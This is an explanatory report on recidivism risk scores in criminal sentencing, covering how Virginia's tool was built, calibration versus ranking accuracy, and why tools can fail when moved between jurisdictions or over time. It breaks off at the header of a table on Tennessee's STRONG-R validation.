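# Recidivism risk scores in criminal sentencing: transfer between jurisdictions and effects on judges' decisions

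## What is a recidivism risk score, and how does it reach the judge?

A recidivism risk score is a statistical estimate of how likely a person is to commit a new offence within a stated period. A risk tool calculates the score from facts about the person, chiefly age and criminal record. The tool may be a one-page form with points or a trained computer model. Courts in the United States, Canada and several other countries give these scores to judges at sentencing, sometimes in a report on the defendant and sometimes on a worksheet that converts the score into a recommendation. Some tools count any rearrest as recidivism, while others count a new charge or a reconviction, and researchers follow people for one to ten years.

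Judges predicted reoffending long before they had tools. Most looked at age and past convictions and presumed that a repeat offender would offend again, according to a 2021 essay in The New York Review of Books. A tool bases its estimate on how often past offenders with the same number of points reoffended. If 30 of every 100 did, the next person with those points gets an estimate of 30%. The figure describes the group, and nobody can tell from it whether this defendant will reoffend.

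Five tools or families of tools matter most here:

- COMPAS is a commercial American product whose owner keeps the weights secret.
- The Level of Service tools (LSI-R and its successor LS/CMI) are Canadian questionnaires on criminal record and on circumstances such as work, family and drug use.
- Virginia's Nonviolent Risk Assessment is a short points form for people convicted of drug, larceny or fraud felonies.
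- Static-99R is a points scale for sexual reoffending by men with a conviction for a sexual offence.
- OxRec is an online calculator that a team at Oxford built from the records of Swedish prisoners.

### Building a tool

Virginia publishes more of its method than most jurisdictions do. The Virginia Criminal Sentencing Commission writes the state's sentencing recommendations for felonies, and its *2025 Annual Report* (2025) describes how it rebuilt the nonviolent form for larceny and fraud.

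Designers of risk tools must build them from old cases, because only those have known outcomes, but the tools will score new defendants. The Commission therefore used a statistical technique called propensity score matching to pair people sentenced in fiscal years 2022 to 2024 with similar people sentenced in 2015 to 2018. Of 4,620 eligible recent offenders, 1,775 remained after exclusions and matching. Matching makes the two groups alike in age, criminal record and offence, but the outcomes still reflect the policing and courts of the earlier period.

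The Commission then defined the outcome as any new arrest that led to a felony conviction within three years of release. This definition excludes misdemeanours and unsolved burglaries. Because the Commission relied on in-state records, it would probably also miss a felony conviction across the border in Maryland.

The Commission then tested candidate predictors with logistic regression, which estimates how much each fact shifts the odds of a yes-or-no outcome, and with survival analysis, which estimates how long people go before reoffending. Both methods identified the same predictors. The Commission kept age and previous incarcerations on the form. It removed gender, previous felony convictions and being under legal restraint (on probation, say) at the time of the offence, because their statistical effect was absent or unstable. It added previous felony convictions for crimes against a person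 and an arrest within the last 12 months. The Commission excluded race as a matter of policy, but it also adjusted the points to reflect the influence of the demographic factors it had left out. The report describes this adjustment in one sentence.

The Commission converted the regression weights into points, giving the most to defendants under 21 and the next most to those with ten or more previous incarcerations. It then chose the cutoff, the score at which the recommendation changes, on policy grounds. The Virginia statute, as FindLaw reproduces it, required the Commission to study whether 25% of eligible offenders could go to alternative sanctions, so the Commission set the cutoff where about 27% of larceny and fraud offenders would be classed as low-risk. Under the old form, that share had gradually risen to 42%. In simulations, fewer than 16% of the people below the new cutoff reoffended,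 which the Commission considers very low. If the legislature had asked for 40%, the Commission would have set a higher cutoff from the same data, and some defendants would have received a different label for the same record. Unless the law provides otherwise, changes in the annual report take effect on the following 1 July, in this case 1 July 2026.

### From points to sentence

The scale below uses the four factors of Virginia's revised form. The points and the cutoff are invented.

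| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Age: under 21 / 21–29 / 30–43 / 44 or over | 7 / 4 / 2 / 0 |
| Previous adult incarcerations: ten or more / one to nine / none | 5 / 2 / 0 |
| Previous felony conviction for a crime against a person | 2 |
| Arrest within the last 12 months | 2 |
| **Cutoff for an alternative sanction** | **5 or fewer** |

Suppose a man of 34 pleads guilty to stealing tools worth $1,800. He has served two jail terms, has no felony conviction for a crime against a person, and had another arrest five months ago. He scores 2 points for his age, 2 for the jail terms and 2 for the arrest. His total of 6 is one point too high to qualify. If the arrest had been thirteen months ago, he would have scored 4 and qualified.

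In Virginia a prosecutor or probation officer first fills in the ordinary guidelines worksheet, and then the risk form only if the worksheet recommends incarceration. People with a current or past violent felony conviction are ineligible for the risk assessment, as are those who face a mandatory minimum term. Suppose the worksheet recommends one to two years in prison for the man in our example. A risk score of 6 leaves that range unchanged, but with a score of 4 the judge also sees a recommendation for an alternative to prison, which in practice may mean probation, drug treatment or a jail term of under twelve months. The judge must announce in court that he or she has reviewed the guidelines, and may impose a sentence outside them but must give written reasons for doing so.

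Judges depart from the recommendation more often than the official agreement rate suggests. According to the Virginia Criminal Sentencing Commission, the form recommended an alternative for 49% of 4,225 eligible offenders in the year to June 2025, and judges imposed one on about half of those. The Commission reports 88% agreement in these cases because it counts a judge as agreeing if the sentence is either the recommended alternative or a term in the ordinary range. A judge who sends a low-risk thief to prison for eighteen months is therefore counted as agreeing, despite having rejected the recommended alternative. Such departures are a large part of why *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) detected no gain in public safety and no fall in incarceration after Virginia adopted the tool.

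The nonviolent form can only help a defendant, but Virginia's separate tool for sexual offences can lead to a harsher recommendation. The guidelines always recommend prison for scores of 28 or more. They also raise the top of the recommended range by 50% for scores of 28 to 33, by 100% for 34 to 43, and by 300% for 44 or more. At 34 points, for example, a maximum of ten years becomes twenty. The bottom and midpoint of the range stay the same, so the guidelines allow a longer sentence without recommending one.

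A judge may also receive a score without the calculation behind it. Prosecutors charged Eric Loomis, a Wisconsin man, as the driver in a drive-by shooting. He denied that charge and pleaded guilty to two lesser ones, fleeing a traffic officer and using a vehicle without the owner's consent. According to the essay in The New York Review of Books, the probation office's presentence report included a COMPAS score that put him at high risk of future violence. The judge cited the assessment aloud and sentenced him to six years. Nobody can say how much of that sentence came from the score. Researchers in Virginia can at least compare a sentence with the worksheet's recommendation, but a label in a probation report gives them no recommendation to use for comparison.

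### Ranking, probability and missing outcomes

A tool's discrimination and calibration are easy to confuse. Discrimination is how well the tool ranks reoffenders above non-reoffenders. Its usual measure is the AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a randomly chosen reoffender scores higher than a randomly chosen non-reoffender. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1.0 is a perfect ranking. Calibration is how closely the tool's predicted risks match actual reoffending rates. The US Bureau of Justice Assistance's *What is Validation?* gives the example that of 100 people with a predicted risk of 40%, about 40 should reoffend.

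A tool can do well on one and badly on the other. Imagine 300 people in three equal groups:

| Group | Predicted risk | Number who reoffend, of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 10% | 5 |
| Medium | 30% | 15 |
| High | 80% | 40 |

Here 60 people reoffend and 240 do not, which gives 14,400 possible pairs of one reoffender and one non-reoffender. The reoffender has the higher score in 10,700 of them, counting ties as half, so the AUC is 0.74. That is a respectable figure. *The predictive performance of criminal risk assessment tools used at sentencing* (Fazel, Burghart and colleagues, 2022) found AUCs from 0.57 to 0.75 in large independent studies. But every percentage in the table is twice the actual reoffending rate. A judge who reads "80%" is looking at someone from a group in which most people do not reoffend, and a cutoff at 25% would class the medium group as above the line when its actual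 rate is below. Halving all the predictions, a form of recalibration, would fix this without changing anyone's rank, so the AUC would stay at 0.74. The AUC therefore can't be used to tell whether a tool needs recalibration, and only two of the 36 studies in the 2022 review reported calibration.

The base rate, the share of a population that reoffends within the follow-up period, is 20% in this example. Other accuracy figures are hard to interpret without it. Virginia's revised form classifies 77.87% of cases correctly, compared with 77.39% for the old factors. But in any group where 22% reoffend, a rule that predicted nobody would reoffend would be right 78% of the time. The Bureau of Justice Assistance illustrates the converse with corn seeds. If only a tenth of all seeds will grow, a buying guide that picks good seeds half the time is useful, even though that success rate sounds low.

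An AUC also depends on the mix of people in the test. Stevenson and Doleac note in the August 2023 online appendix to their paper that it is easy to rank a 70-year-old leaving prison after forty years as lower risk than a 19-year-old with a drug conviction. A tool used only on low-level property and drug offenders has few such easy pairs to rank, and its AUC will be lower for that reason alone. Testing a tool on the cases used to build it raises the AUC. Designers therefore often hold some cases back. With 1,000 past defendants, they might build the model on 500 and test it on the rest. The AUC of 0.70 that the Commission reports for its new form comes from the study's own 1,672 cases, and a later test on new cases may well give a lower figure.

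All of these measures have the problem of selective labels, meaning that reoffending in the community can be observed only for people whom a court has released. If judges imprison the 40 defendants who worry them most and release 60, the records show how the 60 behaved but contain no outcome for the other 40 over the same months. Most of the 40 are eventually released, and a tool like Virginia's starts their three-year follow-up period on that day, but by then they are older and prison may have changed them for better or worse. No one can observe how they would have behaved on probation, which is what the sentencing judge wanted to know.

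### Bail, sentence, prison and parole

Officials use risk scores at four points in a criminal case. At bail, a judge or magistrate decides whether the defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. At sentencing, after conviction, the judge chooses the punishment. Prison staff then classify the prisoner, which determines the security level and often the treatment programme. In places with parole, a board may later decide on early release. The judge's sentence has more effect on time served where there is no parole. Virginia, for example, abolished discretionary parole from 1995. Since July 2022, people serving time there for certain nonviolent felonies can earn enough credit to leave after 67% of the term the judge orders, and all others must serve at least 85%.

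Tools are sometimes used at one of these stages based on evidence from another. Fazel and colleagues include COMPAS in their review of sentencing tools, but the three COMPAS studies they found followed probationers, parolees, and men leaving assessment and treatment centres.

Bail is attractive to researchers because judges make many bail decisions and the outcomes come quickly, but the question is narrower than at sentencing. A bail judge asks mainly whether the defendant will come back to court and whether he will commit a crime in the meantime. The Virginia Criminal Sentencing Commission found that, of defendants released before trial in 2023, 13.9% were charged with failing to appear and 18.6% were arrested for a new offence that carries jail. Neither figure is directly comparable with the rate of felony convictions within three years of release. Similarly, a tool such as the Public Safety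 Assessment (PSA), which scores these bail-stage risks, would not measure the risk that concerns a sentencing judge.

The larger difference between bail and sentencing is their purpose. A federal sentencing statute of 1984 requires judges to consider the need "to protect the public from further crimes of the defendant", and a risk score is relevant to that need. Judges must also consider just punishment, deterrence of others, and training or treatment that the defendant may need. A recidivism score measures none of these and sometimes conflicts with them. Virginia's new form gives the most points for youth, but a judge may well think that a 19-year-old deserves less blame than a 40-year-old for the same theft. If a bail judge releases someone with a high score, a reasonable first guess is that the judge disagrees about the risk. A sentencing judge may accept the prediction in full and still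 release the person because a longer sentence seems undeserved. Bail studies can therefore show whether judges read and react to a score, but they are weaker evidence of what judges will do with it when they must also consider punishment.

### Where courts use scores

There is no official register of where courts use risk scores at sentencing. The fullest American list, in the appendix by Stevenson and Doleac, names 27 states with some form of risk assessment at sentencing as of August 2023, and six more where at least one county uses or permits it. The total is only a rough guide, because many entries rest on documents from 2011 to 2017 and "use" covers very different practices. Colorado's entry concerns only sex offenders, New York encourages risk assessment but doesn't require it, and Iowa is listed because its supreme court ruled in 2019 that judges may consider the scores. Virginia is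 unusual in having built the score into a statewide worksheet, which it has done since July 2002.

Evidence from outside the United States is patchier. A 2022 review by Fazel and colleagues said that tools inform sentencing in many high-income countries, but the 36 studies it found came from only seven countries. In those studies, Canada and Singapore used the Level of Service tools in routine presentence work. One Canadian sample included 24,758 people, and staff in Singapore scored men convicted of sexual offences to judge whether they were suitable for community supervision. In England and Wales, prison and probation staff complete a different instrument, OASys, and the only validation studies of it that the review found were by its developers. The Netherlands adopted OxRec, whose weights came from data on another country's prisoners.

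## Why can a tool that works in one jurisdiction fail in another?

The weights in a risk tool reflect how age, criminal record and other facts were related to reoffending among particular people, under particular police and courts. A court elsewhere can rely on the scores only to the extent that the same relationships hold there. If X stands for these facts, called predictors, and Y for reoffending, the tool estimates P(Y|X), the probability that someone with given predictors will reoffend. P(X) describes the mix of people who come before the court, and P(Y) is the base rate, the overall share who reoffend. All three can differ between jurisdictions, and so can the way officials record X and Y.

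### Different people and different base rates

When jurisdictions differ only in their mix of defendants, a tool's predictions stay correct, but its AUC can still fall. *Shift Happens* (2021), a paper on adjusting prediction models, defines this situation, covariate shift, as a change in P(X) with no change in P(Y|X). For example, a tool might sort defendants into two groups, with reoffending risks of 40% and 10% that are correct everywhere. In county A, half the defendants fall into each group, and the AUC is 0.70. Prosecutors in county B divert most minor offenders before trial, so nine in ten defendants sentenced there belong to the 40% group. The AUC in county B is 0.56, because most of the people being ranked have the same score.

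Medical researchers see the same effect. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) describes a test of 104 models of cardiovascular risk on new patients. The median AUC fell from 0.76 to 0.64, and about a third of the fall occurred because the new patients were more alike than the original ones.

Few tools are accurate everywhere, however, and a tool can predict poorly in a place with a different mix of people if its designers had little data on some of them when setting its weights. The first Level of Service questionnaire came out of work with 112 halfway-house residents in Ontario and Manitoba. According to *Never Going to Let You Down* (Hamilton, Kigerl and colleagues, 2024), the residents were white men and the scoring has changed little since. (Hamilton and colleagues have ties to a rival tool, the STRONG-R.) A sample of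 men can't show how unemployment or family trouble relates to reoffending among women.

The base rate is 37% in county B and 25% in county A, but the predictions need no correction. They do need correcting when more people reoffend at every score. The simplest case is prior probability shift, also called label shift. The proportion of people who reoffend, P(Y), changes, but the spread of scores among reoffenders and among non-reoffenders, P(X|Y), stays the same. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Prior-Shift Adaptation* (2021) gives the example of a diagnostic model during an outbreak of disease. The symptoms are the same as before, but a patient who has them is more likely to be ill.

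Suppose a tool built where 20% of people reoffend gives a man a 30% risk, and a court uses it where 40% reoffend. The correction uses odds, which are the probability of reoffending divided by the probability of not reoffending:

1. The man's odds are 0.30 / 0.70 = 0.43.
2. The base-rate odds are 0.20 / 0.80 = 0.25 in the old place and 0.40 / 0.60 = 0.67 in the new one, which is 2.67 times as high.
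3. His new odds are 0.43 × 2.67 = 1.14, and 1.14 / 2.14 gives a probability of about 53%.

The multiplication follows from Bayes' theorem. A person's odds of reoffending equal the base-rate odds times a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more common his score is among reoffenders than among non-reoffenders. Here that ratio is 1.71. The correction assumes that the ratio is the same in both places and that the tool was calibrated to begin with. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) cautions that many trained models give overconfident probabilities.

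The table applies the same assumption to 2,000 invented defendants in each place.

| Score group | Predicted risk | Reoffenders, old place | Reoffenders, new place | Actual rate, new place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10% | 120 of 1,200 | 240 of 1,050 | 23% |
| Medium | 30% | 180 of 600 | 360 of 675 | 53% |
| High | 50% | 100 of 200 | 200 of 275 | 73% |

The AUC is 0.71 in both places because each risk group contains the same share of reoffenders and the same share of non-reoffenders in both. The low group, for example, contains 30% of reoffenders and 67.5% of non-reoffenders. If the court treats anyone with a risk of 40% or more as high-risk, that cutoff separates the groups correctly in the old place. In the new place, the 675 people in the medium group have an actual rate of 53% but still score below the cutoff, so the court misclassifies a third of its defendants. Moving a tool from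 the place with more reoffending to the place with less harms defendants instead, because someone with a score of 53% has an actual risk of 30%.

This calculation assumes that P(X|Y) stays the same between jurisdictions. That assumption suits diseases better than crime, because an illness causes its symptoms but a future burglary does not cause an earlier conviction. Where crime is more common, people who do not reoffend may well have longer records too, and then P(X|Y) changes along with the base rate. In county B, the correction would raise a correct prediction of 40% to 54%. A court therefore needs to know how often local people reoffend at each score, as well as overall.

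### When the same facts carry a different risk

People with the same recorded characteristics may reoffend at different rates in different places. Statisticians call this difference in P(Y|X) concept shift. *In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2020) compared about 2,000 bail-stage cases from Broward County, Florida, with about 250,000 from Kentucky, counting a new charge as recidivism if it led to a conviction. The recidivism rate was highest among people aged 18 to 29 in Broward, but among those in their early to mid thirties in Kentucky.

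Wang and colleagues also used a computer program to build a very short points form for each place, to predict recidivism within two years. The Broward form gives one point for being 31 or younger, one for four or more earlier misdemeanour charges and one for any charge in the last three years. The Kentucky form does not include age. It gives one point for two earlier arrests, two points for three or four, and three points for five or more. On both forms, scores of 0, 1, 2 and 3 mean risks of about 12%, 27%, 50% and 73%.

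A 25-year-old man whose only earlier arrest led to a charge last year has a risk of 50% on the Broward form and 12% on the Kentucky form. A 50-year-old man with five arrests long ago and few misdemeanour charges has a risk of 12% on the Broward form and 73% on the Kentucky form. If the two courts swapped forms, each would rank these men in the wrong order.

The two forms probably exaggerate the contrast, because a three-line form leaves out facts that may matter almost as much as those it includes. The age curves are also imperfect evidence of concept shift because they do not control for criminal record, and Kentuckians in their thirties may have had longer records than Floridians of the same age. Still, models that Wang and colleagues trained in either place ranked people less accurately in the other, even when both used the same list of predictors.

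### Different records

Two jurisdictions may also record the same criminal history differently. *Impact of predictor measurement heterogeneity across settings* (Luijken, Groenwold and colleagues, 2019) describes this with the equation W = ψ + θX + ε, where X is the more exact measurement, W is the rougher one, ψ is a constant error, θ is a proportional error and ε is random noise. For example, if a county's database omits a fifth of each person's earlier convictions, θ is 0.8.

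Luijken and colleagues simulated medical models whose users measured a predictor less precisely than the designers had. The AUC fell, and the predictions became too extreme. A very high recorded value is partly measurement error, so the person is usually closer to average than the model predicts. When users measured the predictor more precisely than the designers had, the predictions were too close to the average. A county with better records than the designers had may therefore get worse calibration.

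A tool can also fail because facts are missing or typed in wrongly. In San Francisco, court staff entered the nine facts used in the Public Safety Assessment by hand. *A Risk Assessment of a Pretrial Risk Assessment Tool* (Faddoul, Ruhrmann and Lee, 2020) cites a bail case there in which a defendant was assessed as low-risk because of an entry error and then committed a murder. Results from tests on old files that researchers coded carefully may not hold for the scores that busy staff produce. *Quantitative prediction error analysis to investigate predictive performance under predictor measurement heterogeneity* recommends building and testing a model on data collected with the same procedures that will be used in practice.

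Jurisdictions can also define recidivism differently. RisCanvi, a tool for prisoners in Catalonia, counts recidivism only when a court sentences someone to prison and the person enters it, according to *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026). Many American tools count any rearrest. Hamilton and colleagues add that Canadian researchers can look up reoffending in a central criminal-history database, while American records are scattered. The length of follow-up matters too, since tracking the same people for three years will find more reoffending than tracking them for one.

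Even rearrest means different things in different cities. *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues, 2021) examines police records of violent crimes in 16 US states from 2007 to 2016, including about 2.7 million simple assaults. It covers only incidents with one victim and one offender. Police made an arrest in 26% of simple assaults in Memphis and 54% in Nashville, both in Tennessee. State rates ranged from under 35% in Arkansas to 82% in Vermont. Some of this variation may come from record-keeping, since an agency that fails to report incidents without an arrest will appear to make arrests in a larger share of cases.

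A tool trained on rearrests estimates the product of two probabilities:

P(arrest | X) = P(offence | X) × P(arrest | offence, X)

This formula ignores wrongful arrests and repeat offences, but it illustrates the problem. Suppose that 40% of people with a certain score commit another simple assault that comes to police attention, in both Nashville and Memphis. Police would rearrest about 22% of the group in Nashville and about 10% in Memphis. A tool built on Nashville's arrests would then predict more than twice as many rearrests in Memphis as occur, even though people in both cities reoffend at the same rate. The gap in arrests also affects the predictors, because after four such assaults a person would on average have about two arrests on record in Nashville and one in Memphis.

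Researchers often treat arrests for violent crime as the least biased measure available, because the racial mix of people arrested roughly matches the mix that victims describe in surveys. Fogliato and colleagues argue that this overall match can hold even when the chance of arrest varies widely between offences and places. Across the 16 states, police made arrests in 57% of simple assaults with a white offender and 43% of those with a Black offender. Much of the gap came from geography. Memphis accounted for 51% of Tennessee's incidents with Black offenders but 5% of those with white offenders, and police within the city arrested both groups at similar rates. A tool trained on statewide rearrests could therefore understate assaults by Black offenders relative to those by white offenders. For drug and traffic offences, where police go looking for violations, minorities face a higher risk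 of arrest, so the tool would overstate their offending relative to that of white people.

### What recalibration can repair

Most of the repairs are easiest to describe for a logistic model, which has the form

log odds of reoffending = α + β₁X₁ + β₂X₂ + … + βₚXₚ

Here α is the intercept, which is the same for everyone, and each β is the weight of one predictor. *Methodological guidance for the evaluation and updating of clinical prediction models*, a review of 70 papers advising medical researchers, lists the usual ways to update a model, including recalibrating the intercept or slope and re-estimating the individual weights.

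An intercept adjustment adds the same amount to everyone's log odds so that the average prediction matches the local rate. In the base-rate example, the amount is the logarithm of 2.67, or 0.98, which raises the man's prediction from 30% to 53%. A slope adjustment also multiplies everyone's log odds by a single number. With a multiplier of 0.5 and no other change, a prediction of 10% becomes 25% and one of 80% becomes 67%, which helps if the original predictions were too extreme. Neither adjustment changes the AUC if the multiplier is positive. Full refitting re-estimates every weight from local cases and can change the ranking.

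| | Intercept adjustment | Slope adjustment (with intercept) | Full refitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local data needed | Scores and the overall reoffending rate | Scores and outcomes for people across the range of scores | Every predictor and outcome for a large sample |
| Different mix, same risks | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed |
| Different base rate, same spread of scores within each outcome | Repairs | Repairs | Repairs |
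| Different relation between predictors and reoffending | No | Only if all weights change in proportion | Repairs |
| Predictors recorded differently | Only a constant error | Partly | Adapts the weights, but cannot recover missing facts |
| Arrests in place of offences | No | No | No |

Data requirements rise quickly as more of a tool is re-estimated. In *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models*, the intercept adjustment required one new estimate, the slope adjustment two and the refit fifteen. Van Calster and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that even testing an unchanged model requires at least 100 to 200 cases of the rarer outcome. Where 20% of people reoffend, that means following at least 500 to 1,000 people. The rule is crude, and Snell, Archer and colleagues (2021), in *External validation of clinical prediction models*, found sample sizes calculated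 by simulation more reliable. A small county that refits a tool on a few dozen reoffenders may get weights that mostly reflect chance. It would probably do better to adjust the intercept and accept some error in the weights.

A jurisdiction with no local outcome data has fewer options. In 2016 Tennessee's legislature gave the state's correction department six months to adopt a risk tool. Hamilton and colleagues describe how the developers of the STRONG-R selected people already assessed with the tool who statistically resembled Tennessee's offenders. The developers used this substitute sample to build the first Tennessee version, which the state began using in 2017. The method can correct for a different mix of people, but it assumes that people with the same characteristics reoffend at the same rate in both places. *Improving Fairness in Criminal Justice Algorithmic Risk Assessments Using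 Conformal Prediction Sets* (2020) states the same condition for a related method, which gives some past cases more weight than others. Tennessee could not check that assumption until it had its own outcome data, which the developers later used to revise the tool.

More local arrest data cannot correct the error that comes from using arrests to measure offences. In the Nashville example, the tool predicts a rearrest rate of 22% in Memphis, where the recorded rate is 10%, so an analyst lowers the intercept until the two agree. The tool now predicts arrests accurately, but the share of people who commit another assault is still 40%. A Memphis judge who reads 10% as the risk to the public would underestimate it by three quarters. Refitting the weights to Memphis arrests would keep this error, and the weights would then also reflect which offenders police tend to catch. Rape led to arrest in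 roughly a quarter of the recorded cases that Fogliato and colleagues studied, far less often than aggravated assault, so a tool that predicts violent rearrest will tend to understate the risk from people who commit rape.

An analyst would need a separate measure of offending to correct the scores. Victim surveys include crimes that nobody reported to police, and in 2019 victims reported only about two in five violent incidents. But an analyst cannot use these surveys to tell which person on probation committed an offence. Researchers have asked offenders directly about their crimes, mostly in studies of young people in a few places, such as Philadelphia and Maricopa County, Arizona. Fogliato and colleagues warn against assuming that those results hold for older people or other areas.

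### Drift and missing outcomes

The same causes operate over time within one jurisdiction, as police change their priorities, legislatures redefine offences, and people grow up in different conditions. Montana, Nagin and colleagues (2023), in *Cohort bias in predictive risk assessments of future criminal justice system involvement*, measured the effect in a sample of 1,057 people who grew up in Chicago. They trained models on people born between 1979 and 1988 to predict arrest between the ages of 17 and 24, then applied the models to people born in the mid-1990s.

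A simple logistic model overpredicted arrest in the younger group by about 89%, so a prediction of 38% corresponded to an actual rate of about 20%. Its AUC fell from 0.73 to 0.67. Some of the weights had also changed, so adjusting the intercept alone would not have corrected the model. Having an immigrant parent or other caregiver was associated with fewer arrests in the older group but, for first-generation immigrants, with more arrests in the younger group. Models that included arrests at 17 or 18 still overpredicted later arrests, though by less. The sample came from the general population, and the models relied partly on childhood circumstances, so the error may not be the same size in sentencing tools. The direction of the error is also unpredictable. Arrests fell steeply in Chicago over most of this period, and a tool built during such a fall would underpredict if arrests later rose.

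The AUC can stay stable despite this kind of drift. Van Calster and colleagues give the example of EuroSCORE, which predicts the risk of dying in hospital after heart surgery. In Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011, the average predicted risk rose from 5.6% to 7.6% while actual mortality fell from 4.1% to 2.8%, yet the AUC showed no steady decline. Courts may keep a tool for a long time. Hamilton and colleagues recommend a new validation every three to five years, but New York City used a bail tool from 2003 until 2020 without updating it, according to Montana and colleagues. Judges' use of a score can also cause drift if it changes whom they release or how closely officers supervise the people released.

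Validating a tool on local data is a safeguard, but the results can mislead when the data cover only released people, a problem known as selective labels. Suppose 100 defendants each have a predicted risk of 40%, and 40 of them would reoffend if the court released them all. The judge knows things that are not on the form, such as a recent threat or a place in a treatment programme. She imprisons 50 people, of whom 30 would have reoffended, and releases 50, of whom 10 do. An analyst who looks only at the released group finds a reoffending rate of 20% and concludes that the tool doubles the true risk. If the analyst then halves the predictions, they will be too low for the full group of defendants, which is the group the next judge has to sentence.

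The error depends on how judges decide whom to imprison. If they used the score alone, the people released at each score would be a representative sample of everyone with that score, and the calibration results would be sound wherever enough people were released. The AUC would still tend to fall, as it did in county B. In practice, judges use both the score and what they see in court, and strict judges release a different group of people than lenient judges do. A tool may therefore seem to lose accuracy when it moves between two counties with identical defendants, and refitting it on released people would make its weights partly reflect the local judges' choices.

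## How have risk tools performed outside the places where they were built?

Researchers have often tested the main sentencing tools on new groups of offenders, but most tests measure only how well the tools rank offenders by risk, not how well they are calibrated.

### The 2022 review

The 2022 review by Fazel and colleagues covers 36 studies of 11 tools commonly used at sentencing, with 597,665 people in total. Of these studies, 27 were independent, meaning that no developer of the tool was an author, and they included 177,711 people. AUCs ranged from 0.57 to 0.75 in the main analysis, which used the 16 independent studies with more than 500 people each.

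The LSI-R averaged 0.64 over six of these studies, five of them American and one Australian. The Static-99, a scale for sexual reoffending, averaged 0.66 over four. The Post Conviction Risk Assessment (PCRA), the tool of the US federal probation system, had the highest average, 0.73, but its studies all followed people under federal supervision, so none tested it outside that system. Because the main analysis included only two studies of the PCRA, the reviewers considered the evidence too limited to say that any tool was better than another. They found no eligible validation of Virginia's nonviolent form.

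AUCs tended to be higher in small studies and in those with a developer among the authors. The highest figure for the Static-99 came from a study of fewer than 500 people in which its developers took part. Developers may more carefully train the staff who fill in the forms, or they may have a stake in a good result, and the review can't separate these explanations. Most studies that collected data at the presentence stage reported AUCs of 0.70 or more, but several were also small or had a developer as an author, which makes the results less encouraging for judges.

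The reviewers rated 14 of the 16 main studies as having a high risk of bias. In ten American studies, the researchers could usually find new offences only in one state's database. The reviewers concede that their checklist came from medicine and may be too strict for research on crime. Fazel helped to build OxRec, which the review counts among the better tools, and so had some interest in finding fault with its older rivals. But the AUCs come from other people's studies.

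### Predicted and actual reoffending on the Static-99

The two studies in the review that reported calibration both tested the Static-99 on American men. They used the ratio of expected to observed reoffenders, which is the number the tool predicts divided by the number who reoffend. A ratio of 1 means the predictions are right on average.

In the larger study, of 17,455 men released from custody in one state, the ratio was 1.90, meaning that police arrested 100 men for a new sexual offence within five years for every 190 the tool predicted. The 95% confidence interval was 1.75 to 2.07, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference. If the error were the same at every score, a man with a predicted risk of 20% would have an actual risk of about 10.5%.

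The other study, whose lead author was a developer of the Static-99, followed 475 men released from Californian prisons and found a ratio of 1.30. The interval ran from 0.87 to 1.96, which is consistent with anything from slight underprediction to predicting almost twice the observed rate. The two studies' results are compatible, but the Californian estimate is too imprecise to show that the tool was well calibrated there.

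Both ratios are averages, so errors in opposite directions at low and high scores can cancel out. Both are also based on arrests, so a ratio of 1.90 shows that the tool overpredicted arrests in that state, but it is weaker evidence of how many men offended again.

### Direct tests of transfer

A tool may have a low AUC in a new place because it was built for a different population, or because the local offenders are hard for any tool to rank by risk. Researchers can tell which explanation is right by testing the imported tool and a locally built one on the same people.

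*Accuracy of Recidivism Prediction Scales* (1995), an American study, tested four scales (RAND, INSLAW, SFS81 and CGR) on different groups of offenders and at different stages of the criminal process. The scales used familiar factors such as adult and juvenile record, age at arrest, drug use, schooling and work. None of the four performed very well or very consistently. The study concluded that, until measurement improved considerably, theories about the causes of reoffending would matter less than the statistical properties of the sample and the scale.

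Wang and colleagues directly compared local and imported models using their bail-stage data from Broward County and Kentucky. They trained nine kinds of model in each place, using only predictors recorded in both, then tested each model on held-out cases from its own place and on cases from the other. The table gives the AUCs of four of the nine kinds for any recidivism within two years.

| Model | Broward defendants: Broward model | Broward defendants: Kentucky model | Kentucky defendants: Kentucky model | Kentucky defendants: Broward model |
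|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.669 | 0.615 | 0.739 | 0.664 |
| Random forest (many decision trees, averaged) | 0.657 | 0.619 | 0.752 | 0.701 |
| Boosted trees (each correcting the last) | 0.659 | 0.617 | 0.757 | 0.689 |
| Short points form | 0.622 | 0.568 | 0.704 | 0.649 |

Across all nine kinds, the Kentucky models scored 0.03 to 0.06 lower in Broward than the local models did, and the Broward models scored 0.05 to 0.12 lower in Kentucky. Wang and colleagues infer that jurisdictions should train models on their own data and update them periodically. They suggest that states do this where counties lack the resources.

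The random forest trained on Broward data had an AUC of 0.657 in Broward and 0.701 in Kentucky, while a model trained on Kentucky data reached 0.752 there. The Broward model's AUC was higher in Kentucky because the defendants there were easier to rank, but it still performed worse than the local model. An ordinary validation study reports only the imported tool's AUC, so it can't reveal this loss.

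Geography does not explain all of the loss, though. The Broward models were trained on fewer than 2,000 cases and the Kentucky models on about 250,000. A model trained on so few people would probably do worse anywhere, which may be why the losses were larger in Kentucky. The study did not test this by training a model on 2,000 Kentuckians. The two places also defined recidivism differently. In Kentucky a new charge counted only if it led to a conviction, but in Broward the researchers counted every new charge because they had no conviction data for later charges. The predictors based on earlier charges differed in the same way.

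For some outcomes, the outside model was as good as the local one. Three of the nine Kentucky models were slightly better than the corresponding local models at ranking Broward's defendants by their risk of a new felony charge within two years. Only about 340 people in the Broward data had such a charge. With so few cases to learn from, chance errors in a local model can cancel out the benefit of using local data.

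The swap tested only how well people were ranked by risk. The two-year recidivism rate was 45.5% in Broward and 20.4% in Kentucky, so the predicted probabilities may well have been less accurate than the ranking.

A second comparison comes from Tennessee and involves a tool for prison, probation and parole. Hamilton and colleagues used the STRONG-R, which was built on people under supervision in Washington State, to score 17,689 people in Tennessee with the original weights. They then tried two replacements, one built from a substitute sample of Washingtonians similar to the Tennessee group and one refitted to Tennessee's own outcomes. The figures below are averages over four outcomes: violent, property, drug and any felony reconviction within two years.

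| | Original weights, Washington | Original weights, Tennessee | Substitute sample, Tennessee | Refitted, Tennessee |
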